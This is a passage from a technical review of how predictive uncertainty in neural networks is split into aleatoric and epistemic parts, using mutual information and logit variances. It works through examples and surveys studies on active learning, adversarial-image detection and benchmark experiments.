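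They applied BALD to two-class Gaussian process models, for which both terms have a closed form. In these models class A's probability is $\Phi(f)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $f$ has a Gaussian posterior with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The predictive entropy is the entropy of a forecast that gives A the probability $\Phi(m/\sqrt{1+v})$. For the expected entropy, they replaced the entropy of $\Phi(f)$, as a function of $f$, with a bell-shaped curve that is easy to average:

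$$\mathbb{E}\big[H\big] \approx \ln 2\,\frac{K}{\sqrt{v+K^2}}\, \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{m^2}{2(v+K^2)}\Big), \qquad K^2 = \frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}.$$

With $m = 0$ and $v = 1$, the probability of A is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the exact expected entropy is 0.5 nats. The formula gives 0.5004 nats, so the mutual information is 0.193 nats, computed without sampling.

In their comparison of uncertainty measures, Schweighofer and colleagues credit Houlsby and colleagues with introducing the measure and Gal, one of the inventors of Monte Carlo dropout, with helping to popularise it in 2016. With dropout, the user averages the outputs of the random runs for the first term and the entropies of the same runs for the second, so the split needs no extra runs.

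Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, labeled the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Their networks predicted continuous quantities and had two sources of randomness, a distribution over weights and an extra random input that represented unobserved influences on the outcome. They tested the split by using the network to select its own training data in three small problems, for 150 rounds, and repeated each experiment five times. They scored the results by the log-likelihood of test data, where higher is better.

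| Problem | Chosen by mutual information | Chosen by total entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise whose size depends on the input | −1.79 | −1.92 |
| Outcomes that follow one of two curves at random | −2.04 | −2.06 |
| Simulated system with an abrupt reset at one edge | 1.18 | 0.57 |

Mutual information helped clearly in the first and third problems. In the second, total entropy and mutual information rose in the same places, so the choice between them hardly mattered. Depeweg and colleagues also found that the split depended on how they approximated the posterior. One setting of their training method gave a split similar to that of a slow, accurate sampling method, but ordinary variational inference did not. These were all small regression problems, so the results don't establish that the split works for large image classifiers.

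### What the mutual information measures

The two forms used by Houlsby and colleagues let us interpret mutual information as the average amount of information a label would give about the weights. For example, if the three samples stand for networks that are equally likely to be right, the entropy over which one is right is $\ln 3 = 1.099$ before any label arrives.

| Label | Its probability | Updated probabilities of the networks | Remaining entropy |
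|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.412 | 0.807, 0.096, 0.096 | 0.624 |
| B | 0.588 | 0.001, 0.499, 0.499 | 0.703 |

The average remaining entropy is 0.670. Subtracting it from 1.099 gives 0.428, the same number as before. After label B, almost all of the remaining entropy concerns the choice between networks 2 and 3. No further label for this input could settle that choice, because the two networks make the same prediction here, though they may differ greatly on other inputs. *Looking at the posterior* (Linander, Balabanov and colleagues, 2022) makes the corresponding point about single weights. A network's irrelevant weights can remain completely undetermined, and they contribute nothing to the mutual information if a label would leave them as undetermined as before.

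The expected gain is calculated from the model's own forecast for the unknown label and its posterior over the weights. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) therefore warns that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified.

The derivation of the identity also shows that mutual information is the average divergence of the networks' predictions from their mean. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, consider a user who draws one network at random. Predictive entropy is then the average cross-entropy between that network's prediction and the averaged prediction, and mutual information is the part due to the mismatch between them. Drawing a few networks that all fit the training data in the same way will miss mismatches,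 even when other networks fit equally well but predict something else. They designed a search for such networks because they expect dropout and ensembles to underestimate mutual information.

For samples that lie close together, mutual information is roughly a scaled variance. Expanding $p \ln p$ to second order around $\bar p_c$ gives

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \frac{v_c}{\bar p_c}.$$

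For the two samples (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the approximation is 0.0200 and the exact value 0.0201. When the samples lie far apart, the approximation can be too low or too high. It is too low for the three samples (0.354 instead of 0.428) and for the unusual animal (0.5 instead of 0.693), but too high when one sample in ten is certain of A and the other nine are certain of B (0.5 instead of 0.325). *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a second-order expansion of the entropy to give each class its own share, so a user can see which classes the samples disagree about.

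Dividing by $\bar p_c$ gives rare classes a large influence. A class whose probability is 0 in half of the samples and 0.02 in the other half adds 0.0069 nats to the mutual information. If the two probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51 instead, the variance is still 0.0001, but the class adds only 0.0001 nats. Disagreement about a rare but serious disease is therefore easier to detect with mutual information than with plain variance.

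Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, derived a simpler approximation by replacing $\ln p$ with $p - 1$, which gives the sum of the variances without the division. They offered it as an explanation of why earlier researchers had done fairly well with the variance of the softmax outputs, a measure with no theoretical basis. But $p - 1$ is close to $\ln p$ only when $p$ is close to 1, and the approximation loses the extra weight on rare classes. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, adopted it because their detector adjusts how often it samples each hidden unit to minimise each input's uncertainty, and the variance is much easier to minimise than the mutual information.

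The scaled variance also shows how the mutual information falls as data accumulate. After $n$ tosses of a bent coin whose probability of heads is near $p$, the variance of the estimated probability is about $p(1-p)/n$. Dividing this variance by $p$ and by $1-p$, then adding the two results and halving the sum, gives a mutual information of about $1/(2n)$, whatever the bias. That is about 0.005 nats after 100 tosses and 0.00005 after 10,000. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, the mutual information for classifiers also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and that classes with a small true probability count for more. The expected entropy approaches the entropy of the true class probabilities.

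### The limit set by the number of samples

Mutual information is the information a label gives about which of the $S$ samples is right, so it cannot exceed the entropy over the samples, which is at most $\ln S$. It also cannot exceed $\ln C$, because the label has only $C$ possible values. For an ensemble of five networks, $\ln S$ is 1.609 nats. This limit has no effect with two classes, because $\ln 2$ is smaller, but with 1,000 classes $\ln C$ is 6.908 nats, so the number of networks restricts the value.

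Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, derived the limit from the log-sum-exp function that programs use to average probabilities. Let $h_c$ be the highest probability that any of the samples gives to class $c$. The average cannot exceed $h_c$, and it is at least $h_c/S$, because the sample that gave $h_c$ contributes that much on its own. Taking logarithms and averaging over the classes gives

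$$-\sum_c \bar p_c \ln h_c \;\le\; H(\bar p) \;\le\; -\sum_c \bar p_c \ln h_c + \ln S.$$

Each sample's probability of a class is at most $h_c$, so the expected entropy is at least the left-hand side. The predictive entropy can therefore exceed the expected entropy by at most $\ln S$. For the three samples, the highest probabilities are 0.998 for A and 0.881 for B. The bounds on the predictive entropy are 0.076 and 1.174, and its value is 0.678.

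Five networks reach the limit when each is certain of a different class. Their mutual information is then 1.609 nats, and it would be the same for an input on which a thousand more networks would name only those five classes and for one on which they would name hundreds. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that the measure saturates, so different degrees of unfamiliarity can get similar scores. Training more networks raises the limit slowly, by 0.693 nats for each doubling. (Few samples also bias the estimate downwards, since the expected entropy has no such bias and the mutual information inherits all of the predictive entropy's.)

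Aldomà and colleagues trained five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers. The house numbers were concentrated among the inputs with high predictive entropy, but many CIFAR-10 images were there too, and the mutual information of the house numbers was not systematically higher. The limit on mutual information does not fully explain this, because it compresses only scores near 1.609. A house number that all five networks confidently assign to the same class would have mutual information near zero even without the limit.

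### Noise belongs inside each weight sample

The split is meant to separate uncertainty about the weights from other uncertainty, which matters for networks that learn a spread for their logits. In the second section, a single network with learned noise produced the logits (2, 0) and (0, 2) equally often. A program that treats these as predictions from two sampled sets of weights computes an expected entropy of 0.365 and a mutual information of 0.328. But the noise represents variation in the labels, and the example includes no uncertainty about the weights, so the mutual information between the label and the weights should be zero.

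The remedy is to average over the noise first, separately for each weight setting (the inner average of the nested formula in the second section), and then apply the identity to the $S$ results. For the single network, the inner average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693, and the mutual information is zero. The averaged prediction and the predictive entropy stay the same, because averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging all at once.

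With more than one network, both kinds of spread are present. Suppose noise makes class A's lead over B either 4 or 0 in the first network and either 0 or −4 in the second, with equal probability in each. The probability of A is then 0.982 or 0.5 in the first network and 0.5 or 0.018 in the second. Averaging over the noise gives 0.741 for the first and 0.259 for the second.

| Method | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
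|---|---|---|
| Four separate samples | 0.392 | 0.302 |
| Noise averaged within each network | 0.572 | 0.121 |

Both rows add up to 0.693 before rounding, but the first makes the mutual information two and a half times too large. The chain rule for mutual information shows where the excess comes from:

$$I(y;\, w, \epsilon) = I(y;\, w) + I(y;\, \epsilon \mid w).$$

The flat list of samples measures the left side. The last term is the information a label gives about the noise that produced it, which doesn't help predict the next label because that label will have its own noise. An active-learning program that used the left side would spend its budget on inputs with noisy labels, the mistake the split was supposed to prevent.

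For each weight setting, Depeweg and colleagues correctly averaged over their random extra input before computing an entropy. The formula of Houlsby and colleagues for parameters that nobody wants to learn about, such as those that control how smooth the fitted function is, likewise averages over those parameters inside the expected entropy. The inner average needs many noise draws, because with only a few it still varies by chance, and some of the noise is still counted in the mutual information.

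### Ambiguous digits and altered photographs

Smith and Gal did an early study of how the two measures differ on images, focusing mainly on adversarial examples. These are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong with high confidence. Smith and Gal hypothesized that such images lie away from the natural images the network was trained on. If so, different plausible weight settings should give different predictions for them, and the mutual information should be high.

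They first tested this on blends of two handwritten digits from MNIST, using a dropout network. One way to blend two digits is to mix the pixels of their images, which gives a faint overlay that nobody would write by hand. The other is to use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Moving gradually from one image's numbers to the other's, and reconstructing an image at each step, gives images that still look handwritten, some of them ambiguous.

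The predictive entropy was high along both series wherever the class was ambiguous. The mutual information stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder's series but peaked clearly in the middle of the pixel blends. Smith and Gal found the same contrast at the halfway points between 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes. So the mutual information, unlike the predictive entropy, could distinguish an ambiguous but ordinary digit from an image unlike anything in the training data.

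They then tested photographs of cats and dogs on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, replacing its last layer with dropout and a new output layer and running it 20 times per image. The altered images came from three attacks that use the network's gradients to choose the changes. The fast gradient method takes a single step, the basic iterative method takes many small steps, and the momentum method adds a running average of past steps. The unaltered set consisted of test photographs and copies with random noise added. The table gives the AUROC for telling altered images from unaltered ones, with higher uncertainty counting as evidence of alteration. "Strength" is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

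| Attack | Strength | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of predictive entropy | AUROC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 5 | 90% | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum | 5 | 92% | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| Fast gradient | 5 | 56% | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 92% | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| Momentum | 10 | 91% | 0.053 | 0.661 |
| Fast gradient | 10 | 55% | 0.480 | 0.529 |

An AUROC of 0.071 means that the altered image had the lower entropy in about 93% of pairs. Smith and Gal give two reasons. An attack that raises the probability of the wrong class produces a confident prediction, which has low entropy. Many of the ordinary photographs were also ambiguous to the network, which gave them high entropy. Dropout may have contributed to that high entropy, because with the same weights the network was less accurate with dropout on than off.

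The identity explains how the two measures could differ in opposite directions. The altered images tended to have higher mutual information than the ordinary ones but much lower expected entropy, so their predictive entropy, which is the sum of the two, tended to be lower.

Flagging the images with the lowest entropy instead would have given an AUROC of 0.93 for the first attack, well above the 0.73 of mutual information. But that detector would depend on the classifier being unsure about ordinary photographs, and it would flag the clearest pictures first. The result is therefore good evidence that high entropy doesn't indicate an attack, but weaker evidence that mutual information is the best available score.

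Mutual information did only moderately well, since an AUROC of 0.73 means that it ranked more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. It was close to chance for the fast gradient method, and with only the successful attacks included it scored 0.497 and 0.491. An attacker can also target it directly. Mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy, so any change to the input that makes the averaged prediction nearly certain also pushes mutual information close to zero.

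Predictive entropy and mutual information can both be low on images unlike the training data, even without an adversarial attack. Smith and Gal mapped the network's uncertainty using an autoencoder that compresses each digit to two numbers. Mutual information was low near the training digits, as it should be, but the map had "holes" far from them, where the network confidently classified meaningless images, including one it labelled as a 2. In other distant regions, predictive entropy was high but mutual information was low, so a user would have mistaken an image unlike any training digit for an ordinary ambiguous one.

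Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout staying near one mode of the posterior. Pooling samples from several dropout networks, trained from different random starts, removed some of the holes. Smith and Gal note that even such an ensemble matches the true posterior only if the posterior's modes are about equally likely and training finds each about equally often.

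## Splitting the variance of the logits before the softmax

The entropy identity separates the two kinds of uncertainty after the softmax, by comparing class probabilities. Another method separates them before the softmax, using the logits. It needs a network that learns the size of its logit noise, so that every weight sample gives each class a mean logit and a variance.

### A sum borrowed from regression

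The idea comes from networks that predict a number. Suppose one network predicts 4 with a noise variance of 1, another predicts 0 with a noise variance of 3, and both are equally plausible. By the law of total variance, the combined prediction has a variance of 6. Of this, 2 is the mean of the two variances and counts as aleatoric, and 4 is the variance of the two means and counts as epistemic.

Kendall and Gal used this sum for regression with dropout. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, extended it to any method that supplies weight samples, for both classification and regression. Valdenegro-Toro gives the same formulas in the lecture notes and explains that they use logits because a classifier's output probabilities cannot be split directly.

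Let weight sample $s$ give class $c$ the mean logit $\mu_c^{(s)}$ and the noise variance $(\sigma_c^{(s)})^2$. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each class, compute the mean logit and the two variances over the $S$ weight samples:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \mu_c^{(s)}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ale},c} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \big(\sigma_c^{(s)}\big)^2, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epi},c} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \big(\mu_c^{(s)} - \mu_c\big)^2.$$

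2. Put each variance around the mean logits in turn, and average the softmax over $N$ draws of standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon^{(n)}$:

$$p_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mu + \sigma_{\text{ale}} \odot \epsilon^{(n)}\big), \qquad p_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mu + \sigma_{\text{epi}} \odot \epsilon^{(n)}\big).$$

3. Report the entropy $H(p_{\text{ale}})$ as aleatoric uncertainty and $H(p_{\text{epi}})$ as epistemic uncertainty.

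Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori recommend at least 100 draws in the second step. In their tests, this was enough to stop sampling error from changing the predicted class, though an input with two nearly tied classes would need more.

### Two entropies that do not add up

The regression example becomes a classifier if the two numbers give the logit of class A and the logit of class B is always 0, without noise. A's logit is then 2 higher than B's on average.

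| Variance placed around the mean logits | Size | Probability of A | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.881 | 0.365 |
| Aleatoric | 2 | 0.816 | 0.477 |
| Epistemic | 4 | 0.775 | 0.533 |
| Both | 6 | 0.747 | 0.566 |

The aleatoric and epistemic entropies add up to 1.010 nats, which is more than any two-class forecast can have. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori acknowledge that the two entropies do not sum to the predictive entropy, and that only the logit variances can be added. Adding the variances before applying the softmax gives an entropy of 0.566 nats. The network's predictive entropy, computed from the nested average over weights and noise, is 0.577 nats. The two values differ slightly because the logits follow a mixture of two Gaussians, which the method replaces with a single Gaussian.

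The sum is too large because both entropies include the 0.365 nats that the mean logits give without any spread. With two classes, Gaussian noise pulls the predicted probability towards one half but never past it, so neither entropy can fall below 0.365 nats. This minimum depends only on how close the mean logits are, not on whether the weight samples agree.

For the same two networks, the entropy identity gives an expected entropy of 0.411 and a mutual information of 0.167, so by this measure most of the uncertainty is noise. But in the logit split, the epistemic score is higher than the aleatoric one.

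### Full epistemic uncertainty without any disagreement

The floor is most harmful when the mean logits are equal. In the earlier examples, every weight sample gives cat and dog equal probability for the blurred photograph, while predictions for the unusual animal differ between samples. Suppose there are two weight samples and both predict zero logit noise.

| | Blurred photograph | Unusual animal |
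|---|---|---|
| Logits in the two samples | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (10, 0) and (0, 10) |
| Aleatoric entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Epistemic entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy | 0.693 | 0.0005 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.693 |

For the blurred photograph, both variances are zero, so every draw in the second step returns (0.5, 0.5), and the epistemic score is at its maximum even though the samples agree exactly. For the unusual animal, the samples' logits cancel in the mean, so the aleatoric score is at its maximum even though each sample is almost certain. The method gives the two photographs identical scores, so, like the predictive entropy, it cannot tell them apart. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori describe the sampled softmax as unintuitive when the mean logits are equal, but they do not conclude that the method fails to separate such cases.

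Subtracting the floor from each score does not fix the method. In the earlier example, it leaves 0.112 for the aleatoric part and 0.168 for the epistemic part. These sum to 0.280, but the two variances together add only 0.200 to the floor. For both photographs, it leaves zero for both parts, so the scores do not show the disagreement about the unusual animal.

### Reporting the variances themselves

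One defense of the method is to drop the last two steps and report the logit variances. The two variances add up to the total, and the epistemic variance is 0 for the blurred photograph and 25 per class for the unusual animal. *UDF-GMA* (2025), a clinical classifier, keeps both variances on the logit scale.

Kendall and Gal also reported the epistemic part as a logit variance. They trained their pixel-labelling network on a quarter, a half and all of the CamVid street scenes. The epistemic variance behaved as a measure of missing knowledge should. It fell from 0.00196 to 0.00166 and then to 0.00136 as the data grew, and rose to 0.0118, almost nine times as high, when they ran the fully trained network on indoor scenes.

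The aleatoric variance is harder to defend, because a network can express noisy labels by bringing its mean logits closer together, even if the aleatoric variance is zero. Kendall and Gal used an entropy for the aleatoric part, which avoids this problem but puts the two parts on different scales. They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set, but in their segmentation results it rose from 0.111 on street scenes to 0.264 on unfamiliar indoor scenes. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) also questions whether learned variances measure aleatoric uncertainty alone.

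A logit variance is also hard to interpret without the mean. If two weight samples give class A leads of −2 and 2, the variance of the lead is 4 and the mutual information is 0.328 nats. If the leads are 10 and 14, the variance is still 4, but both samples give A a probability of almost 1 and the mutual information is about 0.00001 nats. A user who has a person review inputs with high epistemic variance would treat the two cases the same way.

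The variances can be large when the samples give identical forecasts. The logits (4, 0) and (14, 10) both give A a probability of 0.982, but each class's logit has a variance of 25 across the two samples. The original method then gives an epistemic entropy of about 0.60 nats, while the entropy of each sample's forecast is 0.09 nats. Subtracting each sample's mean logit before computing the variances removes this error. A binary classifier with a single logit, like *UDF-GMA*, does not have the problem.

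Even in regression, where the sum is exact, the variance of the means covers only part of the epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 13 data sets with real inputs and simulated outcomes, so they could compute which functions remained plausible given the data. They compared the uncertainty estimates of 17 methods with the expected error of each model's prediction over those functions. Most methods tracked the spread of the plausible functions better than they tracked this expected error, because they missed the bias of the model's own prediction. For example, if every weight sample gives a model that is too simple in the same way, all of these models make the same mistake and the variance of their means is small.

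### Faces that people label differently

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori tested the original method, with its two entropies, on FER+, a set of face photographs in eight emotion classes. Ten people labelled each photograph, and the shares of their votes estimate the true class probabilities. The researchers trained a small network with learned logit noise on these shares and obtained weight samples using dropout, an ensemble of five networks, DropConnect and Flipout. DropConnect switches off random weights instead of units, and Flipout is a variant of Bayes by Backprop that perturbs the weights differently for each example in a batch.

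They then examined the five test photographs on which the labellers disagreed most. In most cases the aleatoric probabilities resembled the labellers' votes. The epistemic probabilities differed much more between the four methods, and Flipout's epistemic entropy was close to zero on all five photographs, including some that it misclassified. The aleatoric score also varied between methods, although the researchers had expected it to be the same for all of them because label noise is a property of the data. They concluded that the two kinds of uncertainty interact. They rated the ensemble best overall, and it also had the highest accuracy, at 77.8%, compared with 74.8% for a single network and 70.1% for Flipout.

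They attribute Flipout's result to its strong reduction of variance during training. Another possible cause is that they disabled the prior, since without the KL term nothing stops the distribution over the weights from narrowing. Because of the floor, epistemic entropy can be near zero only if the mean logits strongly favour one class, so the Flipout network must have represented the ambiguity of these faces almost entirely as learned noise.

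Five photographs chosen for their ambiguity can't show whether the epistemic score responds to a lack of data. Testing this requires an experiment that varies one kind of uncertainty and holds the other fixed.

### Less data and noisier labels

de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *How disentangled are your classification uncertainties?*, designed two such experiments and used them to compare the logit split with the entropy identity. In one, they retrained networks on smaller and smaller parts of the training set. The epistemic score should rise as accuracy falls, and the aleatoric score should stay the same. In the other, they shuffled a growing share of the training labels, which should raise the aleatoric score and leave the epistemic score almost unchanged.

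A later version of the work combines the results into one number, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error. Let $u_a$ and $u_e$ be the aleatoric and epistemic scores, averaged over the test set, and let $\rho$ be their correlation with the model's error rate across the steps of an experiment. Then

$$\mathrm{UDE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(\big|\rho_{\text{noise}}(u_a) - 1\big| + \big|\rho_{\text{size}}(u_e) - 1\big| + \big|\rho_{\text{size}}(u_a)\big| + \big|\rho_{\text{noise}}(u_e)\big|\Big),$$

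where the subscripts name the label-noise and data-size experiments. A perfect pair of scores has an error of 0. A useful reference point is 0.5, which is the error of a method that reports the same number twice, if that number follows the error rate perfectly in both experiments.

The table gives the results for a small network on CIFAR-10. The first number in each cell is for the logit split and the second is for the entropy identity.

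| Source of weight samples | Epistemic score, data size (ideal 1) | Epistemic score, label noise (ideal 0) | UDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.13 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.30 |
| DropConnect | 0.78 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.49 | 0.48 / 0.33 |
| Flipout | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.31 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.11 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.66 / 0.42 |

With the logit split, the epistemic score correlated almost perfectly with label noise for every source of weight samples except Flipout, where the correlation was 0.73. For dropout and ensembles, the score barely correlated with the amount of data. The floor on epistemic entropy may explain the correlation with label noise. Networks trained on shuffled labels make less confident predictions, so their mean logits move closer together, which raises the epistemic entropy even if the weight samples agree as much as before.

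The researchers repeated the experiments on pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wines and recordings of brain activity. The entropy identity had the lower error in 15 of the 16 combinations of data set and sampling method, all except DropConnect on the brain recordings. Averaged over the four data sets, the error of the logit split ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 depending on the sampling method, always above the reference point of 0.5. The identity's averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.46.

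The identity did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly either. Its expected entropy should not have changed with the amount of data, but on CIFAR-10 it rose as the training set grew, and it had a correlation of about −0.9 with the error rate for both dropout and ensembles. The logit split had the same fault. de Jong and colleagues attribute this to one kind of uncertainty suppressing the other. Their training schedule may also have contributed, because they trained for more epochs on smaller data sets to avoid underfitting, and long training on few examples tends to make networks overconfident.

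Another experiment left one class out of the training data and tested whether the scores were higher on images of that class. The aleatoric score should do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. For ensembles on CIFAR-10, the logit split gave AUROCs of 0.679 for the aleatoric score and 0.709 for the epistemic score, and the identity gave 0.689 and 0.701. Neither method's epistemic score was much better than its aleatoric score, so de Jong and colleagues left this experiment out of their error measure.

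For the identity, the result also depended on how the networks were trained. With three networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, the mutual information had a correlation of only 0.015 with label noise, but the expected entropy still had a correlation of 0.947 with the error rate in the data-size experiment. For an ensemble that started from shared pretrained weights and was adapted to CIFAR-10, the error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Networks that start from the same weights tend to disagree little, and the mutual information was much smaller in this ensemble.

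The error measure has weaknesses. A correlation does not reflect the size of a change, so an epistemic score that rises slightly but steadily with label noise counts as fully contaminated. Shuffled labels also make the right model harder to learn, so some rise in the epistemic score is legitimate. And because the measure uses averages over a whole test set, the scores can be wrong for individual inputs even when the error is low, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge.

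Their comparison also changed both the calculation and the network, because only the networks used for the logit split included learned noise. A cleaner test would apply both calculations to the same network. This is possible because the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues already averages over the learned noise within each of 30 dropout masks, and the entropy identity applies to the resulting averages.

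## Whether expected entropy and mutual information measure the right things

Poor samples could explain why the entropy identity did not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty in de Jong and colleagues' experiments. But several researchers argue that expected entropy and mutual information would be the wrong quantities to compute even with perfect posterior samples. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues make the most detailed case in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

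### Expected noise and actual noise

Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a coin and treats every probability of heads $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The averaged forecast is one half, so the predictive entropy is 0.693 nats. The expected entropy is the mean entropy over all these possible coins:

$$\int_0^1 \big[-\theta\ln\theta-(1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)\big]\,d\theta = \tfrac14+\tfrac14 = 0.5.$$

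That leaves 0.193 nats of mutual information. On the usual reading, 72% of the uncertainty is noise and 28% is lack of knowledge, although the forecaster has never seen a toss. The share attributed to noise grows with the number of classes. If all vectors of class probabilities are equally likely, the expected entropy is $\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1C$, which is 84% of the predictive entropy for ten classes and 94% for a thousand.

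Wimmer and colleagues object that a learner without data should have only epistemic uncertainty. Bayesians commonly represent such a learner with the uniform distribution, so a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be very high for that distribution. Wimmer and colleagues add that the learner has no idea how noisy the coin is. The coin's true entropy could be anything from 0 to 0.693, and 0.5 is only the mean under the uniform distribution.

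The difference between the mean and the truth becomes visible once the coin is tossed. The table shows how the uniform belief changes with tosses of a two-headed coin and of a fair coin that lands heads exactly half of the time.

| Tosses seen | Two-headed coin: expected entropy | Two-headed coin: mutual information | Fair coin: expected entropy | Fair coin: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
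| 0 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.252 | 0.035 | 0.653 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.004 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

As data accumulate, expected entropy, the supposedly irreducible part of the uncertainty, falls to zero for the two-headed coin, while for the fair coin it starts too low and rises. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. Wimmer and colleagues point this out, as do Schweighofer and colleagues in their 2024 comparison of measures.

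A defender can reply that 0.5 is the correct average for the forecaster's stated belief. If a factory makes coins of every bias in equal numbers, their mean entropy is 0.5 nats, and about 60% of them are noisier than that. On this view, the mistake is using a uniform distribution to express ignorance, since it amounts to a definite opinion that most coins are fairly noisy. Wimmer and colleagues partly agree. They write that a single distribution cannot distinguish ignorance from knowing that all possibilities are equally probable, and suggest that ordinary probability may be the wrong tool here.

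The reply justifies the arithmetic, but it also implies that with little data the expected entropy mostly reflects the prior. Someone who believes that labels are nearly deterministic should choose a prior over the class probability that is concentrated near 0 and 1, and mutual information would then account for almost all of the initial uncertainty. Few users of neural networks choose a prior over the weights with the resulting class probabilities in mind.

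Wimmer and colleagues also looked for these effects in trained models, using ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 1% and 100% of the training images. The expected entropy started high and fell as the training set grew in three of the four cases. De Jong and colleagues saw it rise on CIFAR-10. The direction differed between the studies, but in both the expected entropy changed with the amount of data, which a measure of noise should not do.

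### Conflict and ignorance

To examine mutual information, Wimmer and colleagues list properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. These properties concern the second-order distribution, here the belief about the class probabilities.

| Property | Does mutual information have it? |
|---|---|
| It is never negative | Yes |
| It is zero when only one vector of class probabilities remains plausible | Yes |
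| It is highest when all vectors are equally plausible | No |
| It grows when the belief spreads out around the same mean | Yes, although Wimmer and colleagues deny it |
| It stays the same when the belief moves without changing its spread | No |

Their counterexample for the fourth property compares a belief split between the biases 0.45 and 0.95, with mean 0.7, to the uniform belief, with mean 0.5. Because the means differ, the uniform belief is not a spread of the first around the same mean. The property does hold. If the mean stays fixed, so does the predictive entropy, and spreading the belief lowers the expected entropy because entropy is concave, so the difference between them, the mutual information, grows. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with four of the same authors, lists the property as satisfied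 by a class-by-class version of mutual information.

The last property does fail. If two samples give class A the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the mutual information is 0.020 nats, but if they give 0 and 0.2 it is 0.075. Wimmer and colleagues' own example moves a uniform belief from the range 0.3–0.7 to the range 0.45–0.85. The effect there is tiny, 0.027 against 0.030 nats. (They print 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the second figure should also be 0.04.)

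Mutual information can change when every sample's class probabilities shift by the same amount, but it is debatable whether this is a defect. A single label of class A would rule out a sample that gave A probability 0, whereas it would only change the relative odds of samples that gave A 0.4 and 0.6. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* proves that only measures derived from squared error keep the same value under every such shift, so requiring this property means rejecting log loss.

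Most of the dispute concerns the third property. The mutual information of the uniform belief is 0.193 nats, far below the maximum of 0.693, which occurs when the forecaster believes the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Wimmer and colleagues consider this backwards, because a forecaster who knows that the coin always lands the same way gets a higher score than one who knows nothing about its bias. They conclude that mutual information measures divergence between hypotheses.

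Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues defend the maximum in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023). Their example, a machine whose only button always lights the same lamp, either red or green, is equivalent to the coin. In their view, predictive uncertainty depends only on how much the predictions of the remaining possible models differ, not on how many of those models there are.

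*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses the same two-point belief to show that the field has no agreed definition of epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined by disagreement, but close to zero if it is defined by the number of plausible models. A third group of researchers measures it by how much training data lies near the input, which cannot be determined from the belief alone.

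The disagreement is easier to understand over several tosses. With the two-point belief, the first toss gives 0.693 nats of information about the coin and later tosses give none. With the uniform belief, the first toss gives only 0.193 nats, but seven tosses give 0.716 in total and ten give 0.854. The uniform forecaster has more to learn but learns it more slowly. Mutual information for one label ranks the two beliefs by how much the model would learn from the next label. That ranking is useful for choosing a single label to buy, but misleading for judging how far the model is from complete knowledge.

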